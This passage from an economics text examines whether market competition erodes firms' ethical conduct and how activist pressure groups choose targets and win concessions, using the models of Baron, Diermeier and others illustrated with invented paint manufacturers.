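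In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that, under certain conditions, the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. They call this the irrelevance result.

Suppose Birch's managers value the removal of each 50 grams of solvent at $1, and the market still leaves them some profit. A rival becomes more aggressive, so Birch needs to offer customers a better deal. If Birch removed only half the solvent, its extra cost would fall from $1 a tin to 25 cents, and it could cut the price by 75 cents. But the managers would give up something they value at $1 on every tin. However fierce the competition, they prefer to keep the paint solvent-free and make the same price cut, because that costs them only 75 cents of profit a tin.

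The formula from the warm-glow model still holds, with everything measured per tin. Birch chooses x = (m + r)/c, where r is what customers will pay for a little less solvent. If customers prefer the solvent, perhaps because the paint dries faster, r is negative and Birch removes less. Either way, the amount doesn't depend on competition. When customers prefer the solvent, stronger competition means Birch loses them more easily by removing it, but also makes less profit on each sale, so each lost sale matters less and the two effects cancel out.

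### Where the irrelevance result fails

The managers' concern has to grow with the amount they sell, so that they mind two million harmful tins twice as much as one million. It makes no difference whether they count only the harm from Birch's paint or the harm from the whole industry's. If they instead put a fixed value on running a clean company, whatever its size, they may lower their standards when competition increases Birch's sales, because the cost of staying clean rises while its moral value to them stays the same. The opposite happens if new rivals reduce Birch's sales. A firm bound by an absolute duty would keep its standard in either case, and close if nobody covered its losses.

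The cost of behaving well must also grow with sales. A new production line costs the same whether it fills one million tins or four million. If competition reduces Birch's sales, the line costs more per tin, so the managers have more reason to do without it.

Prices must also be free to move. When a regulator fixes doctors' fees, a doctor can't attract patients by charging less, but she can attract any who want opioids they don't need by prescribing more freely. Stronger competition pushes her towards doing so. When customers value ethical conduct, a fixed price has the opposite effect, because firms that can't compete on price compete by behaving better.

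The most important limit for Birch is that it can't keep selling below cost. Its managers might be happy to lose $1 on a sale if the customer would otherwise buy a tin with solvent, because they value the harm this prevents at $2. But someone has to cover the loss. Without outside money, Birch must cut its costs, for example by using the solvent.

Once Dewatripont and Tirole add this break-even limit, much of Shleifer's conclusion holds again. Where customers prefer the less ethical product, very intense competition pulls every firm towards the standard of the least ethical one. Even in a highly competitive market made up entirely of nonprofits, the arrival of a single for-profit firm is enough to lower all their standards.

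Ponthière and Stevens show that the limit also matters when customers favour ethical conduct. In their example, a firm with no moral concern chooses an ethical level of 1, because customers will pay for that much. A virtuous rival chooses 1.75 as long as its profits are comfortable. As competition intensifies, the rival's level falls to 1.57, 1.34 and 1.11, approaching 1, so competition gradually removes what its managers added out of conscience.

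Dewatripont and Tirole likewise find that intense competition leaves the concerns of customers, workers and investors intact. If Birch's investors accept $4 million less in return because they would have given the money anyway, Birch can sell at $10 a tin and survive. A firm's conscience can therefore withstand competition if someone outside its management is willing to pay for it.

Dewatripont and Tirole cite laboratory evidence that fits their account. In an experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), sellers set their own prices and chose between a costly clean product and a cheap polluting one. More competition didn't make them care less about the people harmed by the pollution. In an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), people had no price to set, and each could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse. When the mouse would survive only if all eight people in a group gave up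 the money, many more of them took it. This experiment wasn't a market, but it shows how readily people excuse themselves when they expect others to do the harm anyway. Field studies have produced conflicting results on whether CSP rises with competition.

### What customers can see

The irrelevance result also assumes that customers who care about a firm's conduct can observe it. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) assume instead that customers see only how well an industry behaves on average. They cite scandals such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions, in which one company's misconduct damaged a whole industry's reputation.

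If there are n firms and customers see only the average, one firm's improvement raises that average by 1/n of its size, so customers reward the firm only 1/n as much. The formula becomes x = (m + r/n)/c. Alder removes solvent only because customers pay for it. Suppose they will pay $1 for each 50 grams removed, and c is 50 cents. Alder then removes all 100 grams if customers can check its paint, 25 grams if they see only the average of four firms, and 10 grams if they see only the average of ten.

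In this case, competition from more firms weakens the customers' influence but not the managers' own concern, while the break-even limit weakens only the managers' concern. A crowded industry with thin profits and no reliable labels could therefore lose both. Labels that let customers identify the better firms would restore Alder's reason to remove the solvent. But if customers prefer the harmful product and can't see each firm's conduct, competition improves that conduct, because a firm gains less from behaving badly.

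### Managers, owners or the law

Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that governments worried about ethics should focus more on how firms are run than on weakening competition. They favour measures such as transparency, the choice of board members and legal forms that protect managers who pursue a social purpose. If the least ethical firm sets the standard, who controls that firm matters most. Its shareholders may have moral concerns, and Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2022 model by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales in which shareholder votes do more good than selling shares or boycotting products.

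Baumol wanted to leave such decisions to society as a whole. He thought it was unrealistic to expect firms in competitive markets to sacrifice profit, and he didn't think their owners and managers should choose society's goals. In his view, a responsible company doesn't obstruct regulation and helps in good faith to design it. A ban on the solvent would add a dollar to the cost of every maker's paint, so no rival could undercut Birch by using it.

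## What each type of firm concedes under threat

If the law allows the solvent, an environmental group that wants it out of paint has to deal with the manufacturers directly. Its boycott threat made Cedar, a self-interested firm, remove all 400 tonnes. Whether the same threat would get even more out of Birch, whose managers already care about decorators, depends on how quickly the cost of improving rises and on whether the managers agree with what the group wants.

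### One encounter

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, consisting of a demand, a reward and a threat, without knowing whether the firm is responsive or recalcitrant. With probability p the firm is responsive and weighs the offer as Cedar did. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses any offer.

The activist raises its demand until the cost of meeting it equals the reward plus the harm avoided, because it gains nothing by leaving a responsive firm better off than necessary. If replacing each 100 tonnes of solvent costs Cedar $1 million, the activist can get Cedar to replace 400 tonnes by offering a reward worth $1 million, such as a public endorsement that brings in customers, and threatening $3 million in harm.

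To choose the mixture, the group maximizes

p × (value of the improvement − cost of the reward) − (1 − p) × cost of the harm

The group pays for the reward only if Cedar accepts, and for the boycott only if Cedar refuses. Suppose the group values each 100 tonnes at $1 million, and that delivering a reward or harm of x million dollars costs the group x²/2 million dollars. If p is the chance that Cedar is responsive, the best reward is $1 million whatever p is, because a higher p raises the reward's expected cost and expected benefit in the same proportion. The best harm is p/(1 − p) million dollars, which rises with p because the expected cost of a threat falls as refusal becomes less likely. If p is 50 percent, the group threatens $1 million of harm and demands 200 tonnes. If p is 75 percent, it threatens $3 million and demands 400 tonnes.

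A firm that is likely to give way therefore faces larger demands, backed by larger threats. In the 75 percent case the group expects to gain $1.5 million, so it would not campaign if organizers and publicity cost more than that. Another reason for activists to rely on threats, according to Baron and Diermeier, is that rewards make the objectionable business more profitable and can draw investment into it, while harm drives investment away.

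A firm's good conduct also raises the activist group's demand. If a larger paint maker had already removed 100 tonnes, the group would ask for a total of 500 tonnes instead of 400, so the firm would still concede 400 more.

Cedar might do better by acting first. Under the $3 million threat, it loses $3 million however it responds. If it voluntarily removes 150 tonnes before the threat, it loses only $1.5 million, and the group does as well as it expected to from the campaign. But in a single encounter, the group can still treat those 150 tonnes as the new starting point and make its demand anyway. Baron and Diermeier call this a hold-up problem. Cedar will act first only if the group can commit to leaving it alone afterwards or would turn to another target.

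### Whether to believe the threat

Cedar believed the boycott threat because carrying it out would improve the group's bargaining position with other companies. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) works out how strong a reputation for carrying out threats has to be. In the model, a long-lived pressure group approaches a series of targets, each of which sees how it treated the earlier ones. The targets think the group may be tough, always punishing a refusal. A group that isn't tough has reason to imitate one that is, because targets that fear punishment accept smaller rewards for complying.

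Suppose a boycott costs the group $1 million and the firm $6 million, and half of all firms would refuse any offer. If the group has one more firm to approach, it is certain to punish a refusal only if firms think there is at least a one-in-three chance that it is tough, meaning that it enjoys a fight. With two more firms to approach, the required chance falls to about 10 percent, and with three, to less than 3 percent. A group with many firms left to approach can therefore make believable threats even if firms think it is very unlikely to be tough.

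Repeated encounters also give the group a reason to keep its promises, including the promise not to make further demands, but Baron and Diermeier find a limit to this. The more likely a firm is to give in, the larger the campaign the group would like to threaten. A larger campaign is also more expensive, so the group is more tempted not to carry it out if the firm refuses. A firm that is very likely to give in therefore faces a smaller campaign than would be best for the group in a single encounter.

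If the group can't promise not to exploit a victory, the target firm fights. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the campaign succeeds with probability θh/(θh + f), where h is the harm, f is how hard the firm fights back and θ is the public's support for the campaign. When h and f are equal and θ is 1, the campaign has an even chance of success, and doubling public support raises that chance to two in three. If the group can promise not to exploit a victory, a responsive firm concedes at once and only a recalcitrant one fights.

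### The same threat against different motives

The distinction between responsive and recalcitrant firms does not explain why a firm responds. The following invented example, which is not from Baron and Diermeier, includes the moral motive. It assumes that the activist knows the firm's type, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, offers no reward and will carry out its threat.

Suppose each company also uses 1,000 tonnes a year of a preservative that irritates decorators' skin. In the warm-glow formula, with money in millions of dollars, a firm that removes x hundred tonnes and puts a value of m on each 100 has a payoff from CSP of

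mx − cx²/2

less h if it refuses the demand. Its baseline conduct is x = m/c, as before. Going a further distance d beyond the baseline lowers the payoff by cd²/2. The firm accepts as long as this loss is no greater than h, so the largest demand it will accept is

m/c + √(2h/c)

The moral value m affects where the firm starts but not how far it will move. If c is 2 and h is 9, Cedar, with an m of 0, goes from 0 to 300 tonnes, and Birch, with an m of 2, goes from 100 to 400. Birch ends up with the cleaner paint, but the threat moves both companies by 300 tonnes. Quadrupling the threat to $36 million would only double the concession, to 600 tonnes.

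Two more makers help separate the moral motive from the conduct. Alder's managers have no moral concern, but its customers pay an extra $2 million for each 100 tonnes removed. Dogwood's managers feel bound to remove 100 tonnes but see no moral value in removing more.

| Firm | Why it acts without a threat | Baseline (tonnes) | After the threat (tonnes) | Concession (tonnes) | Profit lost by conceding |
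|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | It doesn't | 0 | 300 | 300 | $9 million |
| Alder | Customers pay for it | 100 | 400 | 300 | $9 million |
| Birch | Managers value each tonne | 100 | 400 | 300 | $15 million |
| Dogwood | Fixed duty | 100 | 316 | 216 | $9 million |

Dogwood concedes least. It has already paid for the cheap improvements, and neither customer revenue nor its managers' moral concern offsets the cost of the expensive ones. Alder and Birch behave identically, although only Birch's managers have a moral motive. The difference is in their accounts. Birch gives up $15 million of profit to avoid a $9 million loss from the campaign, because its managers value the extra 300 tonnes at $6 million for their own sake. A firm that cares only about profit would never accept terms that cost it more than the campaign would.

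*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) also has both types of firm concede equally, but by assumption. It models two internet advertising firms, one with a basic privacy policy and a mission that includes privacy, the other with neither. The first firm's policy is already in place and its cost already paid, so both firms maximize profit from then on. If targeted, each gives up revenue equal to the threatened harm. This is a reasonable way to model a company that has already done its good deeds, but it leaves out a company like Birch, whose managers would also value the next improvement.

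A hired manager who loses one cent for each dollar the company loses, and values each 100 tonnes at $20,000, responds to the threat just as Birch's owner-manager would, because the harm from a boycott and the cost of improving are reduced for her in the same proportion. If the campaign also makes her own life unpleasant, and she would pay $70,000 to avoid that, she will concede 400 tonnes instead of 300, just as she would if the company's losses were $7 million higher. This may be why campaigners sometimes target executives personally. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, recount that during the Rainforest Action Network's campaign against Citigroup's lending to unsustainable mining and logging companies, protesters picketed the homes of its senior executives.

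### When every tonne costs the same

The equal concessions depend on the shape of the cost. Take a drying agent that costs $3 million per 100 tonnes to replace, however much the firm has already replaced, and suppose Birch's managers value each 100 tonnes at $1 million. Without a threat they do nothing, because each step costs three times what they think it is worth. The firm's payoff is (m − c)x, so it accepts any demand up to

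h/(c − m)

A threat of $6 million gets 200 tonnes from Cedar and 300 from Birch. Birch concedes more because its managers' moral concern offsets part of the cost of each tonne the group demands. Baron's 2009 paper describes the morally motivated firm as "softer". If the managers valued replacing each 100 tonnes at $2.9 million, the same threat would get 6,000 tonnes from a company that used that much. If they valued it at more than $3 million, they would replace all of it without being threatened.

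With the preservative, Birch had used up this advantage before the group arrived. Its managers had already removed the chemical until the next tonne was no longer worth the cost to them, so they were no more willing to remove that tonne than Cedar was to remove its first. If costs rise even more steeply, the moral firm concedes less. For example, if the cost is x³/3, the threat is still $9 million and Birch's m is 4, Birch starts at 200 tonnes and will go only to about 385. It therefore concedes 185 tonnes, while Cedar concedes 300.

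An activist therefore can't tell whether a moral firm is soft without knowing what the firm has left to do. A company is a promising target for a threat if its managers half want to make an expensive change but have held back. One that has already done everything it can afford may have little left to concede.

A long campaign can also make the types of firm harder to tell apart. The campaign against Citigroup lasted from 2000 to 2004 before the bank gave in, and several years of boycotts over Nestlé's marketing of infant formula produced no credible voluntary change. Egorov and Harstad model a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose money every day, each hopes the other will stop, and neither can predict when the other will give in. In this kind of equilibrium, the firm must give in just often enough to keep the activist willing to continue, so that rate depends on the activist's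 costs and benefits, not on how much the firm minds conceding. Birch's managers might accept a larger demand than Cedar's at the outset but be no quicker to give in once a boycott had begun.

### Demands the managers think are wrong

So far Birch's managers have agreed with the group about what would be good for decorators and disagreed only about how much to spend. A demand like this is aligned with the firm's values. According to Stanford GSB's *Social Pressures Affect Corporate Strategy and Performance*, activists pressed Starbucks to sell fair-trade coffee because its inclination toward social responsibility made it an attractive target. The company's managers presumably saw some good in the idea before anyone protested.

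Now suppose the group wants Birch to replace the drying agent with a substance that Birch's managers believe is worse for decorators' lungs. The demand conflicts with their values, so m is negative. If they count each 100 tonnes replaced as $1 million of moral damage, they will replace only 150 tonnes under the $6 million threat, compared with 200 at Cedar, whose managers count only the cost. With the preservative, too, an m of −1 would cut the concession from 300 tonnes to about 254. Managers with moral convictions can therefore concede more than a profit-seeking firm on one demand and less on another.

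Shell's managers were in this position over the Brent Spar, and their conviction turned out to have a price.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models opposed demands in a harsher setting. The title means "silver or lead", the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges between taking a bribe and being shot. In the model, an official suffers a loss, possibly a moral one, if he does what a pressure group wants. He gives in if the bribe and the punishment he avoids are together worth at least as much to him as that loss. If betraying his office is as bad for him as losing $5 million, and the punishment is as bad as losing $3 million, a bribe of $2 million is enough. A more scrupulous official needs a larger bribe, a worse threat or both. The model also allows for officials who never accept, and the group has to use resources to punish them without getting what it wants.

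When the group threatens an official, he is worse off whether or not he gives in, so able people stay out of public office. Dal Bó and colleagues mention that intense activism might likewise discourage talented people from becoming chief executives. If so, demands that managers oppose could gradually change who runs a firm. Managers with strong convictions would have the most to lose by staying, and their successors might find the same demands easier to accept.

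### Changing the managers' minds

An activist can also raise m directly. Suppose the group shows Birch's managers convincing evidence that the preservative does twice as much damage as they thought. Their m rises from 2 to 4, and they remove 200 tonnes instead of 100, though nobody has threatened them. The same evidence changes nothing at Cedar unless it also reaches customers who then start to pay for safer paint.

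A threat would have achieved more, since $9 million of harm moves Birch to 400 tonnes on its own and to 500 when combined with the evidence. The effects of argument and threat add up for the preservative but multiply for the drying agent. In the second case, raising m from 1 to 2 has no visible effect by itself, because each 100 tonnes still costs $3 million, but it doubles what the $6 million threat can achieve, from 300 tonnes to 600. An activist who watched only the company's conduct would wrongly conclude that the argument had failed.

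Technical help lowers c. If a group showed Birch how to replace the preservative at half the cost, Birch would go from 100 tonnes to 200 without a threat, just as it did when m doubled. Cedar, which no moral argument will move, would still do nothing voluntarily, but with the same help it would concede 424 tonnes to the $9 million threat instead of 300.

The example assumes that m and h can be changed separately, but in practice trying to change one may make it harder to change the other. Managers may stop trusting evidence from people who are organizing a boycott against them. If the threat undid the whole effect of the evidence, Birch would stop at 400 tonnes. That is still twice what the evidence achieved alone, so a group that wants quick results might accept it, but once the threat lifted, Birch would fall back to 100 tonnes instead of 200.

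In *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism*, Gupta and Briscoe argue that liberal-leaning firms are more likely than conservative-leaning ones to concede to activists, because their decision-makers more readily accept that the firm's activities are connected with the activists' complaint. This fits the idea that firms resist a demand less when it matches their managers' beliefs. But the study concerns companies already facing protests, so it can't show what persuasion without protest would have achieved. A useful test is whether conservative-leaning firms concede more readily than liberal-leaning ones when the protesters are conservative. If they did, agreement with the demand would explain more than a general openness to activists.

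### When the harm depends on the type

In all these comparisons, a campaign would do Birch and Cedar the same harm. But a real company's reputation for responsibility may make a campaign more or less harmful to it, and there is evidence for both.

In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan studied how the share prices of S&P 500 companies responded to product recalls. Companies with better CSR ratings fared better, and those exceptional at both doing good and avoiding harm suffered virtually no damage to their reputations. If Birch's reputation cut the harm from $9 million to $4 million, Birch would concede 200 tonnes of preservative instead of 300. It would then end at 300 tonnes, the same as Cedar.

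King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found in boycott data that a responsible image made companies more likely to be targets. They suggest that such an image creates expectations, which make falling short more noticeable and more damaging. *Virtue Rhetoric in Investor Communications* examines 12 years of unethical events at S&P 500 companies and the language of virtue in their shareholder letters. Investors punished misconduct more severely at companies that had portrayed themselves as virtuous. Connelly and Trudell, describing the research, call this a hypocrisy penalty. If such a penalty raised the harm to Birch from $9 million to $16 million, Birch would concede 400 tonnes and end at 500.

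These findings conflict less than they seem to. CSR ratings try to measure what a company does, while letters to shareholders show what it says about itself. Recalls are also often accidents, so people may give a decent company the benefit of the doubt, whereas campaigners usually accuse their target of deliberate wrongdoing. Birch's record might protect it against a charge of carelessness but make a charge of hypocrisy more damaging. If so, the harm depends on both the firm and the accusation, which an activist can choose.

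Activists can also choose how hard to campaign. In Baron and colleagues' model, the confrontational activist can favour one firm and threaten it with less harm, even though both firms would respond to a given threat in the same way. The target concedes an amount equal to the threatened harm, so the favoured firm concedes less.

In *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014), an activist campaigns by damaging a profit-maximizing firm's reputation. Each improvement in reputation raises profit by less than the one before, so a fall in reputation lowers profit by more than an equal rise would increase it. Under attack, the firm does more than it otherwise would, partly as insurance against such a fall. It also works harder once its reputation has suffered, because it then has more to gain from repairing it. The harm an activist inflicts therefore wins further concessions,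 which it can't do in a single take-it-or-leave-it encounter. The more a firm already does, the less intensely the activist campaigns against it, which gives Birch some protection that doesn't depend on how the public would judge it.

### What a concession is worth to the activist

When we count tonnes, we assume that the group cares equally about each one. If the heaviest exposure does the most damage, the group will care most about the first improvements. Suppose it values the first 100 tonnes at $4 million, the second at $3 million, the third at $2 million and the fourth at $1 million.

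With the preservative, the threat moves Cedar from 0 to 300 tonnes and Birch from 100 to 400. The concessions are equal in size, but Cedar's is worth $9 million to the group and Birch's only $6 million, because Birch had already made the most valuable improvement without being threatened. With the drying agent, both companies start at 0, and the threat moves Cedar to 200 tonnes, worth $7 million to the group, and Birch to 300, worth $9 million. If preparing a campaign costs the group $8 million, it should threaten only Cedar over the preservative and only Birch over the drying agent.

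## Which type of firm an activist targets

An environmental group that can afford only one campaign has to choose between Birch and Cedar. In the examples so far, the group could threaten a fixed amount of harm, and nobody had to fund the threat. Baron's 2009 paper, first circulated in June 2006, adds people who fund the activist, buy from the firms and own their shares. These people's preferences affect both the size of the threat and the choice of target.

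### Three linked markets

In Baron's model, a morally managed firm competes with a self-interested one, and CSP distinguishes their products, much as being solvent-free distinguishes one paint from another. Some citizens care about social causes, out of altruism or for the warm glow. They can buy products that come with CSP, hold shares in firms that provide it, give to a cause directly, or contribute to an activist organization that pressures firms to provide more.

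The firms face customers in a product market, investors in a capital market and the activist in a market for social pressure. Citizens fund the pressure through voluntary contributions. In the 2006 version, the target can fight the campaign, but both sides have a reason to bargain and settle.

A citizen with $10 to spend on protecting decorators has a reason to donate it to the group if the group can use it to get more solvent out of paint than she could by paying extra for Birch's paint. Her donation increases the harm the group can threaten, which lowers the profits and share price of whichever company it targets. In equilibrium, nobody gains by moving money from one option to another, and both CSP and social pressure have a price.

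Changes in one market also affect the others. If the group forces Cedar to remove its solvent, Birch no longer sells the only solvent-free paint and may have to cut its price. If the group instead gets Birch to improve its paint further, the two paints become more different, and Birch can recover some of the cost from customers who value the difference.

Martin (2019), in *Moral management in competitive markets*, writes that Baron's 2009 paper examines a single morally motivated firm, with minimal attention to competition and none to shareholders' decisions. Baron's model includes a rival and a capital market, which is compatible with Martin's description if he means that Baron's shareholders decide only which shares to hold. In Martin's own model, shareholders choose the manager. They may choose a moral one to increase profit, because her commitment to CSP leads the rival to do less of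 it. Owners then partly decide their firm's type, and they would have to consider whether a moral manager would attract activists.

### Why the moral firm may be the easier target

Baron predicts that the activist is more likely to target the morally managed firm, which he calls softer, if citizens do not distinguish CSP that a firm provides for moral reasons from CSP that it provides under pressure.

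The earlier drying agent example illustrates this, although its numbers are invented and its reasoning is much simpler than Baron's. Under a $6 million threat, Birch removed 300 tonnes and Cedar only 200, because Birch's managers value each 100 tonnes removed at $1 million, which offsets part of the $3 million cost. Donors who care only about how much of the chemical is removed from the paint will want the group to target Birch.

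Birch is an even easier target if customers ignore a company's motives. Suppose they pay an extra $1 million for each 100 tonnes it replaces. The same threat then gets Cedar to replace 300 tonnes and Birch to replace 600.

Now suppose customers do care about motives. Birch earns $4 million a year from people who like buying from a company that acts for moral reasons, and they would stop if they saw it give in to a threat. They also pay nothing extra for improvements that an activist has forced. Conceding now costs Birch $4 million before it replaces any tonnes, which leaves only $2 million of the $6 million threat as an incentive to replace them. Birch will replace 100 tonnes, half as much as Cedar, so the group does better by targeting Cedar.

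But customers might see a refusal as proof that Birch never had a conscience. Refusing would then cost Birch $6 million from the boycott and $4 million in lost sales, so Birch would concede 500 tonnes. The activist's choice of target therefore depends on what people infer when a company gives in or refuses.

The prediction also requires the moral firm to concede more than the other firm. Birch conceded more than Cedar over the drying agent, but not over the preservative.

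### Strong activists and weak ones

Baron also predicts that higher-quality activists attract more money, target self-interested firms and obtain more CSP, while lower-quality activists target morally managed firms.

This could happen if a moral firm gives in more easily but has less left to give. Suppose Birch and Cedar each started with 600 tonnes of the drying agent, and customers pay nothing extra for replacing it. A government grant, since withdrawn, once covered $2.5 million of the $3 million cost of replacing each 100 tonnes, up to a limit of 300 tonnes. Birch used the grant in full, because its managers valued the improvement at more than the remaining half a million dollars. Cedar didn't use it, because it would still have lost money. Each company would now concede the following amounts:

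| Harm threatened | Birch concedes (tonnes) | Cedar concedes (tonnes) | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 150 | 100 | Birch |
| $6 million | 300 | 200 | Birch |
| $9 million | 300 | 300 | Either |
| $15 million | 300 | 500 | Cedar |

Suppose two groups have raised $3 million each. The better group has skilled researchers and good press contacts, so it can do $5 of harm with every dollar. The weaker group can do only $1. The better group makes Cedar replace 500 tonnes, or about 167 tonnes per million dollars donated, while the weaker group makes Birch replace 150 tonnes, or 50 per million. Donors who compare the two will move their money to the better group, which could make Cedar replace all 600 tonnes with another $600,000.

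Baron's two predictions about targeting are easy to misread if taken separately. Someone who counted campaigns might find many weak groups pressing moral firms and conclude that activists take advantage of them. Yet most of the improvement, measured in tonnes, might have come from self-interested firms under pressure from a few strong groups.

### Soft in the sense of vulnerable

In Baron's 2016 paper, a firm is soft if it is vulnerable to a campaign, whatever its managers believe. Alder's managers have no moral concern, but the firm is soft because its customers care what is in the paint. A company whose managers shared the moral concern of Birch's but which sold unbranded paint to shipyards would be hard.

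The model covers a continuous range of firms, from very vulnerable to hardly vulnerable, and neither the firms nor the activists have reputations yet. Activists monitor the firms and may campaign against one whose practices they find unacceptable. A firm can forestall a campaign by improving enough that an activist who examined it would leave it alone. Or it can risk a campaign, perhaps improving a little to reduce the chance that the campaign succeeds, which Baron calls mitigation.

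A simple version, again not Baron's own, shows how vulnerability affects what a firm must do. Let v be the chance that a campaign would succeed against a firm that had done nothing, and let x be the share of its solvent that the firm has already removed. Suppose the chance of success is v(1 − x), and that a successful campaign makes the firm remove the rest, which the activist values at G(1 − x). The activist's expected gain is then

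vG(1 − x)²

and it campaigns if this is more than the cost of campaigning, say $1 million. A moderate activist values complete removal at $16 million and a radical one at $64 million. To forestall them, a firm must remove these shares of its solvent:

| Chance of success against a firm that has done nothing | To forestall a moderate | To forestall a radical |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 75% | 87.5% |
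| 1 in 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 in 9 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 1 in 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 in 64 | 0 | 0 |

Baron's model gives the same pattern. Softer firms have to do more to forestall activists, because activists expect to gain more from campaigning against them. Firms also have to do more to forestall radicals than moderates, and radicals target harder firms. Some firms are too hard for any activist to threaten, and they simply maximize profit.

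Forestalling may cost the softest firms too much. Suppose all the activists are moderate and each firm has a one-in-four chance of becoming a target. Removing 25% of the solvent costs $0.2 million, 50% costs $1 million and 75% costs $5 million. A firm that loses a campaign loses $12 million.

The most vulnerable firm could forestall the activists for $5 million, but its expected loss if it does nothing is only $3 million, so it takes the risk. It still removes a quarter of the solvent, because this costs $0.2 million and lowers the expected loss by $0.75 million. The 1-in-4 firm also takes the risk, since forestalling the activists would cost $1 million and its expected loss is $0.75 million. The 1-in-9 firm spends $0.2 million to forestall them and avoids an expected loss of about $0.33 million.

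If donations then raise each firm's chance of becoming a target to 40%, the 1-in-4 firm's expected loss rises to $1.2 million, so it forestalls too. Only the most vulnerable firm still risks a campaign, so the expected number of campaigns falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Baron likewise finds that a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns because more firms act in advance. A year with few campaigns could therefore mean that activists are either weak or very strong.

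Activists in the model have what Baron calls leverage, because a firm that wants to forestall them must do enough to satisfy an activist who has already chosen it. In the example, the 1-in-9 firm removes a quarter of its solvent even though, at the original odds, it had a three-in-four chance of not being chosen. Firms also have some protection because there are more of them than activists can target, which is why the softest firms can gamble on not being chosen.

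Baron writes that when some firms proved too hard to target or too well protected, activists turned to the companies in their supply and distribution chains. A boycott poses little threat to a maker of unbranded ship paint, for example, but activists can reach it through a cruise line that buys the ships. Baron argues that such campaigns exposed many more firms to pressure, and that activists and their donors want to threaten as many firms as possible. Large companies do pass demands along to their suppliers. Abito and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Vandenbergh, which found that more than half of 74 large, mainly American firms imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers that went beyond the law.

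A firm can be soft in both senses. Baron, Harjoto and Jo (2011) studied over 1,600 firms and found that social pressure was greater on firms with higher corporate social performance and on firms with weaker financial performance.

### Weak and sensitive reputations

In *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2019) extend their model of campaigns against a single firm's reputation to two possible targets. When the two firms are in different industries, the activist is likely to target the one with the weaker reputation or the one whose profit is more sensitive to its reputation.

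In the single-firm model, reputation has diminishing returns, which may explain why a weak reputation attracts activists. Suppose a firm earns $10 million with one star, $18 million with two, $24 million with three and $28 million with four. Losing a star costs a four-star firm $4 million but a two-star firm $8 million, so the two-star firm will do more to avoid the loss or repair it. Abito and colleagues note that if each improvement instead added more to profit than the last, the activist would rather help the firm build its reputation, because the firm would then do more.

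This would protect Birch if its good conduct had earned it four stars. But sensitivity could cancel the protection if Birch's customers bought its paint mainly because they admired the company. Sensitivity also helps explain why an activist may target a well-known retailer for harm caused by a little-known supplier.

When firms compete in the same industry, the activist's choice of target depends on how similar their products are. If the products are distinct, the activist tends to target the firm that is already inclined to do more social good, such as the market leader or the more patient firm. In a commodity industry, where customers see little difference between products, the activist targets the firm inclined to do less.

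One possible reason is that a campaign in a commodity market moves customers from one firm to the other. Suppose a boycott of solvent-free Birch sends buyers of a million tins to a rival that still puts 100 grams of solvent in each. This adds 100 tonnes of solvent to the air decorators breathe, while the same boycott aimed at the rival would remove 100 tonnes. If customers are loyal to their brand, few will switch, so the group can target whichever company will respond more.

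### Whether targeting punishes goodness

Global Exchange, a human rights organization, was one of the groups that pressed Starbucks to sell fair-trade coffee. Its fair-trade director, Deborah James, told an interviewer that the company's claim to be socially responsible "opens the door for us to target them". Amer and Bonardi (2023) quote her in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks* and add that Starbucks's managers knew that giving in could make the company look like an easy target to other activists.

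If good conduct attracts campaigns, firms have less reason to behave well. Alder and Birch each removed 100 tonnes of preservative without any threat. This cost each company $1 million and brought a benefit worth $2 million. Alder's came from customers, and Birch's was the moral value its managers felt. A campaign would cost either company $9 million. With a choice of only 100 tonnes or none, both would do better to leave the preservative in if removing it raised the chance of a campaign by more than about 11 percentage points. Birch's moral motive protects the decorators no more than Alder's customers do, because Birch's managers would trade it off against money. Dogwood's managers feel bound to remove the 100 tonnes, so they would do so despite the risk of a campaign.

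In Baron's 2016 model, by contrast, each improvement in a firm's conduct makes a campaign against it less likely to succeed, and a firm that improves enough is safe from campaigns.

Amer and Bonardi argue that good conduct can both protect a firm and expose it to criticism. A firm with a poor record gains little from its first improvement because nobody believes it has changed. A firm with an excellent record gains little from improving further and becomes a more attractive target for stories about hypocrisy. They therefore expected only firms with middling records to improve after seeing activists attack a competitor.

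They tested this on the 350 largest companies listed in London, using environmental scores from 2001 to 2011 and a consumer group's records of activist attacks. Activists were 4.1 times as likely to attack a company whose score was in the top third of its industry as one in the bottom third, and 2.2 times as likely to attack one in the middle third. These ratios don't prove that good conduct caused the attacks, because they don't adjust for company size or publicity. Bigger and better-known companies may have both higher scores and more critics.

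The result for firms that had only seen another company attacked is stronger evidence, because it accounts for size, profits, press coverage and attacks on the firm itself. Two years after activists attacked another company in the industry, firms in the middle third scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 9.7). Amer and Bonardi found no clear response in the top or bottom third. Because the bottom third had only 50 companies, Amer and Bonardi also combined the two groups, and again found no clear response.

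The best reply to the charge that activists punish good behavior is that a campaign can improve companies other than its target. Suppose activists attack the cleanest company in an industry of 30. That company may not change, but if the ten companies in the middle each improve by 5.8 points, the industry gains 58 points in total. Judging the campaign only by its target would miss this gain. The reply fits Baron's suggestion that the threat of activism may have a greater effect than the campaigns themselves.

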